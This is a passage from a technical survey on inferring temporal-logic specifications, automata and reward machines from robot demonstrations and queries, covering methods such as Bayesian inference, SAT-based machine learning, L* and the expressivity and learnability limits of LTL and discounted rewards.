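In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues assume that a task has three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually happen, and requirements that some subtasks come before others. People supply the propositions, the labelling function and the list of possible clauses. The algorithm then estimates the probability of each combination of clauses, so its output includes a measure of uncertainty.

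The prior gives every "always" and "eventually" clause an 80% chance of belonging to the task. For the order of subtasks, the researchers tried three priors:

- All subtasks form one fixed sequence.
- The subtasks form several separate sequences, with no fixed order between them.
- The subtasks form trees, in which each subtask comes before everything on its branches. This prior favours longer sequences.

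The likelihood can be computed without a model of the environment. Each clause in a formula doubles the formula's support from every demonstration that satisfies the clause. This is equivalent to Vazquez-Chanlatte's score if random behaviour satisfies each clause half the time, independently of the others. But it gives a clause the same credit whether it is hard to satisfy or almost impossible to break. A superfluous clause that ten demonstrations all happen to satisfy multiplies the formula's support by 1,024.

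The researchers also tried a likelihood that ignores the number of clauses. It favoured simple formulas that ruled out little, so some reward for strictness seems necessary.

In one simulated task, an agent had to visit three places in order and two others at any time, while avoiding threats. The first prior gave this task a probability of zero, so no number of demonstrations could have revealed it. With either of the other priors, the true formula ranked in the top five after ten or more demonstrations. In another task, the agent had to visit four places in a fixed order. The second prior recovered the exact formula, but the third had not done so after 30 demonstrations.

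In the most informative test, six participants set a dinner table 71 times while a motion-capture system tracked eight pieces of tableware and the participants' wrists. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece and place the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. With the second prior, the true formula was always among the top five. With the third prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also required placing the fork before the spoon.

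Nobody had asked the demonstrators to put the fork down before the spoon, but they usually did, and only four demonstrations broke this rule. Shah and colleagues had chosen their settings so that one demonstration that broke a rule would cancel out four that followed it, but their method still inferred the rule. They consider such extra orderings harmless because a robot that follows them still sets the table correctly. But if the fork is still in the dishwasher, a robot with this rule won't put out the spoon either.

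Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, added recordings of failures. They simulated 24 air-combat exercises, and an expert judged each against three objectives. With the second prior, the inferred formulas predicted the expert's verdicts on unseen exercises with F1 scores of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Recurrent neural networks scored between 0.48 and 0.53, but this was a weak comparison because they had only 18 exercises to train on and just predicted the more common verdict.

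The formulas for these missions also contained extra conditions. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft. The inferred formula included this limit, but also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters, two events that often accompanied success. A mission that lost no aircraft but released no weapons would fail under this formula. Since the formula is readable, an expert can at least find and delete the surplus clauses.

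### Learning an automaton within safety limits

Watanabe and colleagues, whose planner treats the surroundings as an opponent, infer an automaton directly instead of searching through formulas. Their method starts with a tree whose branches are the demonstrations' label sequences, and counts how often people took each branch. It then merges memory states that seem to lead to similar continuations. For example, merging the states after "road" and after "road, road" creates a loop, so the automaton accepts any number of road cells before the goal. The counts become probabilities, which represent the demonstrators' preferences.

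Merging is how the method generalises, and a single setting controls how readily it merges. If the setting is too low, the automaton keeps accidental details, and if it is too high, the automaton loses real requirements. Watanabe and colleagues ran their method on the five demonstrations from the lava grid and saw both errors:

- With a low setting, the automaton correctly required a wet robot to visit the drying tile before charging. But it also required the robot to reach the charger exactly one step after leaving that tile, because every demonstration that included drying had ended that way.
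- With a setting ten times as high, the drying rule disappeared. The automaton required only that the robot reach a charger.

The accidental one-step rule shows how much Vazquez-Chanlatte's learner had benefited from its grammar, which had no "next" operator and so excluded that rule from the 930 candidates. The automaton method took less than 0.01 seconds instead of 95, but it searched a much larger space, where more rules could fit the demonstrations by coincidence.

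Written safety requirements can prevent some of the bad merges. Users write them in a fragment of LTL for rules that a finite trajectory can break, such as "never touch lava". Software translates the rules into a safety automaton and records the automaton's state at every point in the tree. The learner may merge two points only if the automaton is in the same state at both. In the lava example, the automaton has different states for "wet" and "dry", so the learner can't merge a wet point with a dry one.

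Watanabe and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that learns first and removes unsafe behaviour afterwards. Both guarantee that the result breaks no safety rule. But removing transitions after learning requires rescaling the remaining probabilities, which distorts the recorded preferences. On the lava grid, the average error in these probabilities was about 0.0017 with removal afterwards and 0.00007 with safety built in. The simpler method also produced a large automaton, with 13 states.

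With the safety requirements, even the high setting gave a correct automaton. However, the requirements already included the drying rule: a wet robot must not charge for ten steps unless it first visits the drying tile. The demonstrations contributed the goal of reaching a charger and the preferred way of getting there. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but the method did not recover the lost rule from the data.

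The researchers then used a learned automaton to plan on other maps and for a robot that could move only diagonally, and the plans were correct each time. For these tests they picked an automaton close to the true one, which a user who doesn't know the true task can't do. The method also worked on physical robots. An arm learned to build an arch from nine demonstrations, one of them very inefficient, and chose the fastest method it had seen.

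In a cocktail-making test with three demonstrations, the safety rule was meant to stop the robot from using the third liquor before the other two. But the published formula forbids the other two only in the step immediately after the third, so a robot could pour the third first, pause for a step and then pour the rest. The robot still poured in the right order, presumably because the demonstrators had.

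### What remains ambiguous

When the learner infers a formula, the propositions play the role that features play in IRL, and the candidate formulas and the prior determine how far the formula generalises. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* calls good prior probabilities "essential to avoid over fitting" but leaves open which formulas an algorithm should score. The choice of prior matters in practice, since the same 71 dinner-table recordings led to different rules under different priors.

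Repeating the same demonstration can even make a false rule look more certain. If the drivers pass the lamp post on its left because the gate is on that side, every further drive through that gate appears to support the rule "always pass the lamp post on its left".

Important rules can also get too little support. Suppose the yard has so little gravel that random driving avoids it 95% of the time. Five careful drives then give "never touch gravel" a score of only about 1.3. A formula that random driving satisfies 50% of the time scores 32 after five drives, but "never touch gravel" would need 68 careful drives to reach that score. The score measures how difficult a rule was to obey on the training map, which has little to do with how harmful a violation would be. A robot that moves to a yard full of gravel needs this rule, even though the first yard gave almost no evidence for it.

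Many learners use examples of bad behaviour to avoid the bias towards strict formulas, and then choose the shortest formula that separates good from bad. Without bad examples, the shortest formula that fits would be "true". *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) extends this approach to recordings with sensor faults. It allows a limited number of labels in each recording to be wrong, and requires the formula to fit at least one possible correction. In the paper's tests, the learned formulas were closer to the true ones than those from a method that assumed the recordings were correct. But allowing corrections also lets more formulas fit, so the result depends more on the preference for short ones.

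A preference for short formulas can't replace the missing evidence. A delivery robot's rule might be "every pickup is followed by a delivery", or the same rule with the addition "and there is no other pickup in between". The trajectory "pickup, pickup, delivery" separates the two because it satisfies only the first. If the stricter rule is the right one, someone who demonstrates the task correctly will never record that trajectory. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use a similar pair of rules. Their software searches for trajectories on which the remaining candidate formulas disagree and has a teacher label them. After ten initial labelled trajectories, it needed about six more on average to identify each of 36 target formulas, from as many as 5.1 million candidates. The teacher was simulated, and the method is guaranteed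 to identify the true formula only if that formula is among the candidates.

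## Can the hidden stages of a task be recovered, and what should people be asked?

Someone watching a guard on patrol can record every room the guard enters and every turn they take, but not which stage of the round they have reached. A guard in room B may be on the way to C, or may still have to visit A first. Wen's learner could work out the stage at each recorded step because people had written the formula, and therefore the automaton, in advance. Without a formula, a learner has to infer the stages from behaviour or ask about them.

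### Inferring stages from behaviour

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers a reward machine from an expert's behaviour when the learner sees neither the rewards nor the memory states. In the main example, the expert is a simulated agent that patrols rooms A, B, C and D in that order on a 4-by-4 grid, sometimes slipping into a neighbouring cell. The learner gets a table of the agent's action probabilities for each cell and each sequence of room labels that can lead there.

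Suppose the agent is in a cell of room B. If it came through A, it heads for C. If it started in B, it still has to visit A, so it heads there. Since the cell is the same, only the stage can explain the difference, and the two histories must lead to different memory states. But an agent can behave identically at two different stages, so identical behavior doesn't show that two histories lead to the same memory state.

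A satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, then builds the machine:

1. Each variable stands for one possible transition, such as "label B takes memory state 2 to memory state 3".
2. Every memory state must have exactly one transition for each label.
3. If the agent behaves differently in the same cell after two histories, the transitions must take those histories to different memory states.
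4. The solver starts with one memory state and adds another whenever it finds no solution, so it returns the smallest machine that fits.
5. An ordinary IRL algorithm finds rewards for the transitions, using the product of this machine and the map.

The designer can require that staying longer in a room changes nothing, so that the history A, A, A, B, C counts as A, B, C. On the patrol grid, this cut the number of history pairs in step 3 from 168,341 to 7,264. With histories of up to 6 steps, the solver found six copies of the true machine, one for each way of ordering the names of its three later memory states.

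Longer histories could reveal further stages, but only up to a point. If the true machine and the learned one each have at most u memory states and run side by side, the number of combinations of cell, true memory state and learned memory state is at most the number of cells times u². A history longer than that must pass through some combination twice, and cutting out the loop in between leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination. Any error that a longer history could expose therefore also shows up in a history within the limit. For the patrol grid the limit is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, far more than the 6 that were enough. In the version with a hallway between the rooms, the learner had histories of up to 9 steps, because the agent needed five labels instead of three to reach the last stage.

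### What the recovered machine leaves open

Shehab and colleagues guarantee a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that the best policies for the two machines choose actions with the same probabilities in every cell after every possible history. The guarantee covers only the map and labels the learner was given. The usual ambiguity about rewards remains, and there is also some ambiguity about the stages.

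A block-stacking example shows this second kind of ambiguity. A robot had to reach arrangement a and then b without passing through d. Success gave 1 point per step for ever, while passing through d gave 0.2 points once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affected its reward, so it moved at random. With four memory states allowed, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fitted the robot's behaviour. The smallest had three states, one fewer than the true machine, because the robot behaved the same way after succeeding as after failing.

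The same would happen in the delivery yard with a driver who cares only about "no gravel until goal". That driver has nothing left to gain after arriving or after touching gravel, so the learner would merge "done" with "spoiled". The rewards on the transitions can still make arrival more attractive than gravel. But if the robot later gets a second job that it should start only after completing the first, it can't use the merged machine to determine whether to start.

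The guarantee also requires known transition probabilities, exact action probabilities and an expert that maximises reward plus entropy. When action probabilities are estimated from recordings, two estimates will nearly always differ a little even at the same stage, so the learner has to determine which differences are real. The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), extends the results to demonstrations from an optimal policy and adds tests with a robot arm and with data from real mice.

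### When the labels are unknown too

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), the learner is no longer given the room each cell belongs to, so the SAT solver has to find a label for every cell as well as the machine's transitions. The reasoning and the limit on history length are the same as before, but the histories are now sequences of cells.

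In a small simulated warehouse, an agent went back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. From histories of up to 9 steps, the learner identified which cells were which and recovered the machine, with only the names undetermined. It did equally well on the patrol grid, where 9 steps produced over 414 million pairs of histories that had to lead to different memory states. Storing these pairs took about 25 GB, and the researchers gave the solver only a random sample of them.

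They therefore also built a version that selects which pairs to check. On the patrol grid it began with all histories of up to 6 steps, which left 1,152 candidate machines, and then lengthened the histories one step at a time. At each length it did the following:

1. It sampled up to 200 of the remaining candidates.
2. It searched for pairs of histories that ended in the same cell and split the candidates evenly, with half putting both histories in one memory state and half putting them in two.
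3. It looked up the expert's action probabilities after both histories, for at most 250 pairs.
4. If the probabilities differed, it removed every candidate that had put the two histories in one memory state. If they were the same, no candidate dropped out.

By 13 steps, 29 of 30 runs had narrowed the candidates to the true machine. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average. The selective version took about an hour, compared with two hours for the exhaustive version at 9 steps, and stored its pairs in 0.15 GB.

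The learner sent these queries to a computed policy rather than a person, and the policy returned exact probabilities. A person could show what they would do next after a given history, but would have to do so many times before the probabilities became clear. Shehab and colleagues call the method a foundational step, not a complete practical solution.

The learned labels are also hard to reuse. The learner groups four cells together without identifying them as gravel, so it can't label the cells of a new map. The researchers suggest learning labels from perception. In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) had already used visual demonstrations, without predefined propositions, to learn both a reward machine and the key events that move it from one state to the next.

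### Asking whether a run completes the task

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to rely on behaviour alone. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an automaton from two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner presents one sequence of labels and asks whether it satisfies the task. In an equivalence query, also called a conjecture query, the learner presents a whole automaton and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton misclassifies.

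Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe the table in which L* keeps the answers. Each row is a history, each column is a possible continuation, and each entry records whether the two together satisfy the task. For "no gravel until goal", L* would proceed like this:

1. It asks about the empty history and about single labels. Only "goal" satisfies the task, so L* proposes an automaton with two states, "not there yet" and "arrived".
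2. The teacher rejects this automaton and gives the counterexample "gravel, then goal".
3. L* adds the new histories to the table. The empty history and "gravel" had looked alike, since neither satisfies the task by itself, but they now give different results when goal follows. L* therefore adds "goal" as a column.

| History | If the run stops here | If goal comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | fails | succeeds |
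| Gravel | fails | fails |
| Gravel, then goal | fails | fails |
| Goal | succeeds | succeeds |

Each distinct row becomes a memory state, so this table yields "under way", "spoiled" and "done". L* separates histories much as the SAT method does, by finding a situation where they lead to different results. But L* compares whether the task succeeds or fails, whereas the SAT method compares the expert's next action, so L* can separate "done" from "spoiled" even if the driver behaves identically after both.

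Equivalence queries are difficult for people, who would have to read an automaton and find its mistakes. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a reinforcement learner as the teacher. It answers both kinds of query by acting in the environment and observing the rewards.

*Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) combines L* with IRL. Each membership query is a sequence of subgoals. A demonstrator tries to carry it out, and the environment returns whether this completes the task. If it does, the demonstrator records several demonstrations of the sequence. To answer the equivalence query, the algorithm learns a reward in the product of the map and the current automaton, then measures how often the resulting policy succeeds. If the success rate is too low, the algorithm simulates runs until it finds one that the automaton misclassifies.

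The tests used a simulated aircraft flying over a map of buildings, trees, barrels and stones. In the hardest task, the aircraft had to visit four types of region in order and then return to the first type, and any other order meant failure. One intermediate automaton contained the right sequence but let the aircraft start again after a mistake. Successful demonstrations alone could not have corrected this, because none of them would include a mistake. The algorithm found the correct automaton for all three tasks within three rounds.

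The researchers then tested the learned rewards on 10 new, randomly generated maps. On the hardest task, the full method had an average success rate of 0.96, compared with 0.003 for IRL without memory and 0.11 for IRL with one memory bit per region type, which cannot record a second visit to the same type. On the easiest task, where this limit didn't matter, the version with memory bits did nearly as well as the full method, at 0.93 against 0.95.

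This is better evidence of generalisation than Wen's or Djeumou's experiments, which changed only the starting position. However, the learner received correct region labels on every map, and the training environment could report whether any sequence had completed the task. A robot with that signal could also learn from it directly, as Xu and colleagues show. The method is most useful when it is easy to check success but hard to find a good route.

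### Choosing a question that separates two formulas

Roy and Huang don't use equivalence queries because they don't expect non-experts to judge whether a formula captures what they want. The learner keeps a list of all formulas up to a given size that agree with the teacher's verdicts on the runs judged so far. It takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis and compares it with another formula from the list.

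Suppose the hypothesis is "eventually goal" and the rival is "no gravel until goal". The software extends a run one label at a time and works out what each formula still requires. After gravel, the hypothesis still requires the goal, while the rival has failed. Adding goal satisfies the hypothesis, so the learner asks the teacher about the run "gravel, then goal". The teacher only has to judge this counterexample, whereas in L* the teacher had to think of it. Either verdict eliminates one of the two formulas, along with every other candidate that disagrees with the verdict. If no run separates two formulas, they mean the same thing, and the learner discards the rival without asking.

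In the worst case, each verdict removes only one distinct formula, but in the experiments they removed far more. For the largest targets, on average, the learner generated about 3.9 million formulas and needed 20.9 verdicts, including the ten on random runs at the start. Halving 3.9 million candidates until one is left takes about 22 steps. Many of the formulas were equivalent, though, so fewer ideal questions might have been enough.

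The number of questions also depended on which runs the learner could ask about. It needed about six verdicts beyond the initial ten when it could ask about any sequence of events, but only 2.5 when it could ask only about runs that were possible in a given simulated environment. It needed fewer partly because it left some distinctions unresolved. In a taxi simulation, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger and then deliver them" agree on every possible run, because delivery requires a pickup, so the learner may return either one. The two formulas would disagree in an environment where someone else could deliver the passenger. Someone who wants a rule that works in other environments should therefore also ask about runs that are impossible in the present one.

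Random testing is a poor substitute for targeted questions. A faster version of the learner compared its hypothesis with only three alternatives before stopping, and it often stopped too early. In the simulated environments, 300 random test runs caught only 21 of the 135 wrong formulas it returned. The rest differed from the right formula on at most 0.2% of random runs.

The learner can also ask for hints, such as whether something required is missing or events happen in the wrong order. When the learner used hints to restrict its search, correct hints reduced the number of verdicts by up to 16%, but wrong ones lowered the share of successful runs from 100% to between 54% and 74%. Using hints only to decide which rivals to compare first was safe even when the hints were wrong, but it barely reduced the number of questions.

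The simulated teacher never made a mistake, and Roy and Huang leave tests with people and with mistaken verdicts to future work. Mistakes would matter a great deal because the learner permanently deletes every formula that conflicts with a verdict. For example, if a person wrongly accepts "gravel, then goal", the learner deletes "no gravel until goal".

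## What can temporal logic and automata not express?

Roy and Huang's learner can identify a rule only if a formula in its language expresses it. LTL can't express some rules that a person can state in one sentence, and other rules need more memory than any finite automaton has. Even if a formula expresses a task exactly, the robot may be unable to learn that objective to a guaranteed accuracy.

### Patterns and counts

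Suppose an inspection robot must send a status signal on every second step, starting at step 0, and may send extra signals in between. An automaton can check this with two alternating memory states, "even" and "odd", plus a trap for a missed signal. LTL can't express it. The obvious attempt is

signal ∧ G(signal → X X signal),

which requires a signal now and, after every signal, another one two steps later. This is too strict, because a robot that sends one extra signal at step 1 would then have to signal on every later odd step too.

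Pierre Wolper proved in the early 1980s that no other formula works either. A recording in which the robot signals at every step except step k obeys the rule if k is odd and breaks it if k is even. But an LTL formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such recordings with k larger than n, so it can't separate the odd cases from the even ones. A designer can get around this by adding a proposition "even step" to the labelling function and writing G(even step → signal). The labelling function then keeps track of which steps are even, which the formula can't do by itself.

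Finite automata can't keep an unlimited count. Suppose a robot borrows pallets and must return exactly as many as it borrowed. An automaton with ten memory states must reach the same state after two different numbers of pallets between 0 and 10, for example 3 and 7, and then it can't distinguish a robot that owes 3 pallets from one that owes 7. If the robot can never hold more than 20 pallets, 21 counting states and a trap state are enough. For unlimited counts, the machine needs a counter. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) lists counting automata among the recent extensions of reward machines.

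### Degrees, objects and possibilities

A robotic wheelchair should be both quick and comfortable. A formula can require it to arrive within 60 seconds and keep its acceleration below a limit, but it can't express how many extra seconds a smoother ride is worth. When outcomes are random, one policy may satisfy the formula 90% of the time and another 95%, but these percentages measure only how often the robot complies. STL's robustness measures the margin by which behaviour satisfies or violates a formula, which can be a poor guide to how good the behaviour is. Expressing the trade-off between speed and comfort therefore requires a reward in addition to the formula.

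Propositions have to be fixed in advance. "Clear every object off the table" is easy to write for a cup, a plate and a fork, with one proposition for each. If someone puts down a spoon, the formula has no proposition for it, so the robot can satisfy the formula with the spoon still on the table. First-order logic solves this with quantifiers, which can apply a condition to every object.

An LTL formula also applies to one trajectory at a time, so it can't express "the robot must always be able to return to its dock". Two robots can drive down the same ramp and produce identical trajectories, even though only one of them can climb back up. Logics that describe branching futures can express this requirement.

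### What rewards cannot express

Rewards that depend only on the current state and action also have limits. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and its owner wants it to turn the same way at both. For "left, left" to earn more than "left, right", turning left at the second junction must have a higher reward than turning right. For "right, right" to earn more than "right, left", it must have a lower one. No such reward can satisfy both conditions. A reward machine that records the first turn can express this preference, as can an LTL formula.

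*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) adapts a similar example from Abel and colleagues. It also reports Skalse and Abate's finding that such rewards cannot express some tasks with several objectives, some that depend on risk, and some "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do.

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines are at least as expressive as ordinary rewards, but reward machines and LTL can each produce some rankings that the other cannot.

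LTL can't rank three deterministic policies as best, middle and worst in an environment without randomness, because each policy either satisfies a formula or doesn't. An ordinary reward can often express such a ranking.

Reward machines with discounting fail when a tiny change in the policy should make a large difference to its score. Suppose a robot patrols forever and touches gravel with probability ε on each lap. It satisfies "never touch gravel" with probability 1 if ε is 0, but with probability 0 if ε is any positive number, because it will eventually touch gravel. LTL therefore ranks all positive values of ε equally, and below ε = 0. A discounted reward changes continuously with ε, so it can't give all positive values the same score without also giving that score to ε = 0.

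Averaging rewards over an endless run instead of discounting them allows such jumps, but the average doesn't depend on anything that happens only at the start. Two robots that eventually behave alike have the same long-run average, even if one performed very badly at first.

One of their results applies to Djeumou's threshold. Suppose a designer wants at least a 90% chance of success and doesn't care how far the chance exceeds 90%. No method that scores each trajectory and averages the scores can express this, because if success scores higher than failure, a 95% chance of success always beats a 90% chance. Formulas and reward machines both work this way, so the threshold has to remain a separate constraint on the policy.

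These results concern ranking all policies, but a robot needs only one good one. Subramani and colleagues reply that training often falls short of the best policy, and that a correct ranking then guides the learner better. They considered only policies that choose actions based on the present state, and they suspect that the most expressive options are generally too hard to optimise.

### Why some formulas cannot be learned with a guarantee

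A common standard for learning algorithms is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a tolerated error and a confidence level, and the algorithm must find a policy within that error of the best one, with at least that confidence. The number of trials it needs may depend on these two choices and on the size of the environment, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

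Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that an LTL objective meets this standard only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trajectory satisfies it. Their simplest example amounts to a robot in front of a locked door with two unmarked buttons, where the formula is "eventually get through the door". Each press of one button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the other locks it for good with probability p. Otherwise, a press does nothing.

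1. Until the robot has seen the door open or lock, it has no evidence about which button is which, and it can do no better than a guess.
2. The probability that it has seen neither after N presses is at least (1 − p)^N.
3. In at least one of the two possible arrangements, it is therefore wrong with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N.
4. To keep this below a tolerated failure rate δ, N must be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

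For δ = 0.1, this gives 16 presses if p is 0.1 and 1,609 if p is 0.001. The robot doesn't know p, so no number of presses is certain to be enough.

A deadline removes the problem. If the robot has only 100 presses and p is one in a million, even the right button opens the door with a probability of at most 0.01%, so a wrong guess barely lowers the chance of success. Without a deadline, the right button is certain to open the door eventually and the wrong one never does, however small p is.

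A co-safe specification may still fail to meet the standard. "No gravel until goal" is co-safe, but a robot that is still on the road after a thousand steps has neither satisfied nor violated it. Adding "and arrive within 50 steps" makes the specification meet the standard. Zhou and Li's safety rule also met it, because the rule covered 64 steps. The theorem doesn't apply to Wen's or Djeumou's learners, which are given the transition probabilities in advance, but it would if they had to estimate those probabilities from experience.

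Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on the two-action problem with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. They describe several ways to keep some kind of guarantee. A designer can use a formula with a fixed horizon, supply a known minimum for the transition probabilities, or accept an algorithm that reports whatever accuracy it has reached, which may be none. A designer can also change the meaning of the formula.

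### What discounting changes

The usual change to a specification's meaning is discounting, which gives distant events little weight, so a finite amount of experience can be enough to learn from. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, show that discounting can also change which policy is best.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. A sandy shortcut takes one step, but the robot gets stuck there for good 20% of the time. The other route takes one step to a barrier, where the robot waits until the barrier opens at random and lets it through to the goal. Under the specification "eventually reach the goal", the barrier route is better because it is certain to succeed. The table shows the expected return for each route if the robot earns 1 point on arrival.

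| Discount factor per step | Chance per step that the barrier opens | Return by the shortcut | Return by the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 2% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | 0.02% | 0.80 | 0.17 |

A discount factor closer to 1 corrects the choice, but a slower barrier makes it wrong again. Alur and colleagues prove that for any discounted reward machine fixed in advance, there are transition probabilities under which its best policy isn't the best for the formula. Their proof doesn't depend on the size of the machine's memory, so adding more wouldn't help.

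Long-run averages work for "eventually reach the goal" and "never touch gravel", but not for the office robot that has to keep visiting an office forever. A robot that goes once a year satisfies that formula, but its average is almost the same as that of one that never goes. The average can therefore favour a policy that visits every hour but has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently over the yearly visitor. Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine avoids this in every environment, but they leave open whether a machine designed for one particular set of states could.

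Many algorithms for LTL have settings that reduce the distortion. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes these algorithms' objectives as proxies that match the formula only when the settings reach a limit, which no actual run can do. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, add that how close the settings must get to that limit depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

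The changed meaning is not always worse. Someone waiting for a parcel might well prefer an 80% chance of getting it now to guaranteed delivery after 5,000 steps. But a deadline would make this preference explicit, instead of leaving it implicit in a discount factor that engineers often keep at its default value.

Chang and Bansal consider convergence in the limit close to the best guarantee available for general formulas. Under this guarantee, the policy eventually becomes optimal, but there is no bound on how long that takes. Earlier algorithms achieved this for goal-reaching tasks by estimating every transition probability. Chang and Bansal's algorithm doesn't estimate these probabilities, so its memory grows with the number of state-action pairs rather than with the number of possible transitions. On a standard set of benchmarks, it needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best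 earlier method.

The algorithm assumes that the robot can't stay forever in any group of states before the task ends. The delivery yard breaks this assumption, because the robot could keep driving back and forth along the road. Software would first have to merge each such group into one state, which requires knowing which moves are possible.

### How large the automaton can become

Even when an automaton exists, it may be too big to use. The standard translation of a formula has two stages, and each can cause exponential growth. The first stage builds an automaton that tracks which parts of the formula still have to come true, and a formula with n parts has up to 2ⁿ combinations of them. Choosing this automaton's next state may require knowing what will happen later, which a robot in a random environment can't know. The second stage therefore builds an automaton that tracks the set of states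 the first one could be in, and there are up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ such sets.

Some formulas need this much memory. Suppose a robot reads parcel codes of n bits, one bit per step, and the last code must match an earlier one. The formula compares the codes bit by bit, so its length grows roughly with the square of n. But the automaton has to record the set of codes that have appeared. With 3 bits there are 8 possible codes and 256 possible sets, while with 5 bits there are 32 codes and about 4.3 billion sets. The product model multiplies the number of sets by the number of map cells.

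Formulas for robot tasks usually need far fewer memory states than the worst case. "No gravel until goal" needs three, and most tasks in the experiments so far needed only a few more. The worst case matters more for software that infers formulas, since it may return one that nobody would have written by hand.

### Recent extensions

*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) replaces propositions with first-order conditions. In a warehouse, for example, a condition can require the robot to be within a given distance of an object with ID H123 and weight below 10. A general-purpose solver checks the condition at each step, so designers don't have to program a labelling function for each condition. They can also create a new task by changing the numbers in a formula. The solver still depends on correct measurements of the position, ID and weight.

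The full logic is undecidable, so no program can answer every question about its formulas. Olivieri and colleagues therefore leave out the operators that compare a variable's value now with its value at the next step. The remaining logic translates back into LTL for finite trajectories, so the extension makes individual conditions more expressive but adds no new patterns over time. Because quantifiers apply only within a single step, the language can express "eventually, every object is in the box at the same time", but not "every object that touches the table must be wiped at some later point", which requires tracking each object through time.

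The experiments used simulated parking and reaching tasks with conditions about distances and positions, so they don't show how well the method handles "every object". The formulas gave reward only for success, which made learning difficult. To help, the researchers replayed each attempt as if the automaton had been in other memory states, and also as if the place the robot reached had been its goal. On the hardest parking task, training produced a successful policy only with both kinds of replay.

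STL needs a different kind of memory because of its time bounds. Suppose a robot must return to base within 30 seconds of every visit to a work area. After three visits in quick succession, it has three deadlines to track. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, keep a list with a separate clock for each such obligation. The list can grow without bound, so they limited it to 50 entries in their tests, and an obligation that doesn't fit counts as a failure. A policy's return generally gives only a lower bound on its probability of satisfying the formula, but a policy that earns the maximum return is certain to satisfy it.

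They tested this on five simulated control tasks, against policies that received up to 500 past observations or used a recurrent network as memory. The first formula required the system to reach one region and then another while staying within safe limits. The reward machines did better in every environment except one, where the other methods were competitive. When they added a 30-step deadline for returning to the centre, the other methods did much worse, while the reward machines reached optimal or nearly optimal success rates.

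The competing methods also used a different reward, based on robustness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the memory. However, a version of the reward machine with true-or-false conditions succeeded almost as often as the graded one. The graded conditions mainly increased the margin of success. Similarly, in Li's experiments with the Baxter arm, progress through the automaton mattered more than graded scores. Bozkurt and colleagues also used a default discount factor of 0.99 throughout, instead of the factors their theory requires, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to the policies they trained.

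Adalat and Belardinelli extend LTL so that each proposition has a value between 0 and 1, such as how close a pole is to upright. Registers store the lowest and highest values so far. The robot can then receive a reward at every step. If it breaks a safety rule, it gets no positive reward for the rest of the run, so good performance elsewhere can't make up for the violation.

The number of monitor states grows only linearly with the length of the formula, partly because the registers hold the history. The published definition gives the policy the monitor's state but not the register values. The monitor's state changes in the same way whatever the robot does, so the policy would also need the register values to determine whether the robot has already completed a subtask.

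Their graded formulas led to better task completion than true-or-false formulas in 11 of 12 simulated environments. The largest gain was in Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing upwards. Average completion during training was 95% with graded formulas and 5% with true-or-false ones. The exception was Frozen Lake, where graded formulas reached 59% and true-or-false formulas 62%. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that in grid worlds, straight-line distance to the goal can mislead a robot because it ignores obstacles. The environments' own hand-written rewards beat the graded formulas in 9 of the 12, although some of those rewards used information that the formulas didn't have.

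### Which gaps a learned reward can fill

None of these extensions can determine how much comfort a passenger would give up for speed. Demonstrations can help if they include situations where the two conflict. A learned reward can also capture preferences for which nobody wrote a proposition, such as keeping away from a noisy machine, if its features include the distance to that machine. It may score a new object sensibly because the object resembles familiar ones, but the score can be arbitrary, as with Amin's modelling clay.

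Wen's grid experiment showed that a learned reward can't replace memory the automaton lacks. If the automaton is in the same state whether 3 or 7 pallets are owed, the reward can't distinguish the two cases either, unless a feature counts the pallets. Methods like Shehab's can infer additional memory states from behaviour, but only finitely many.

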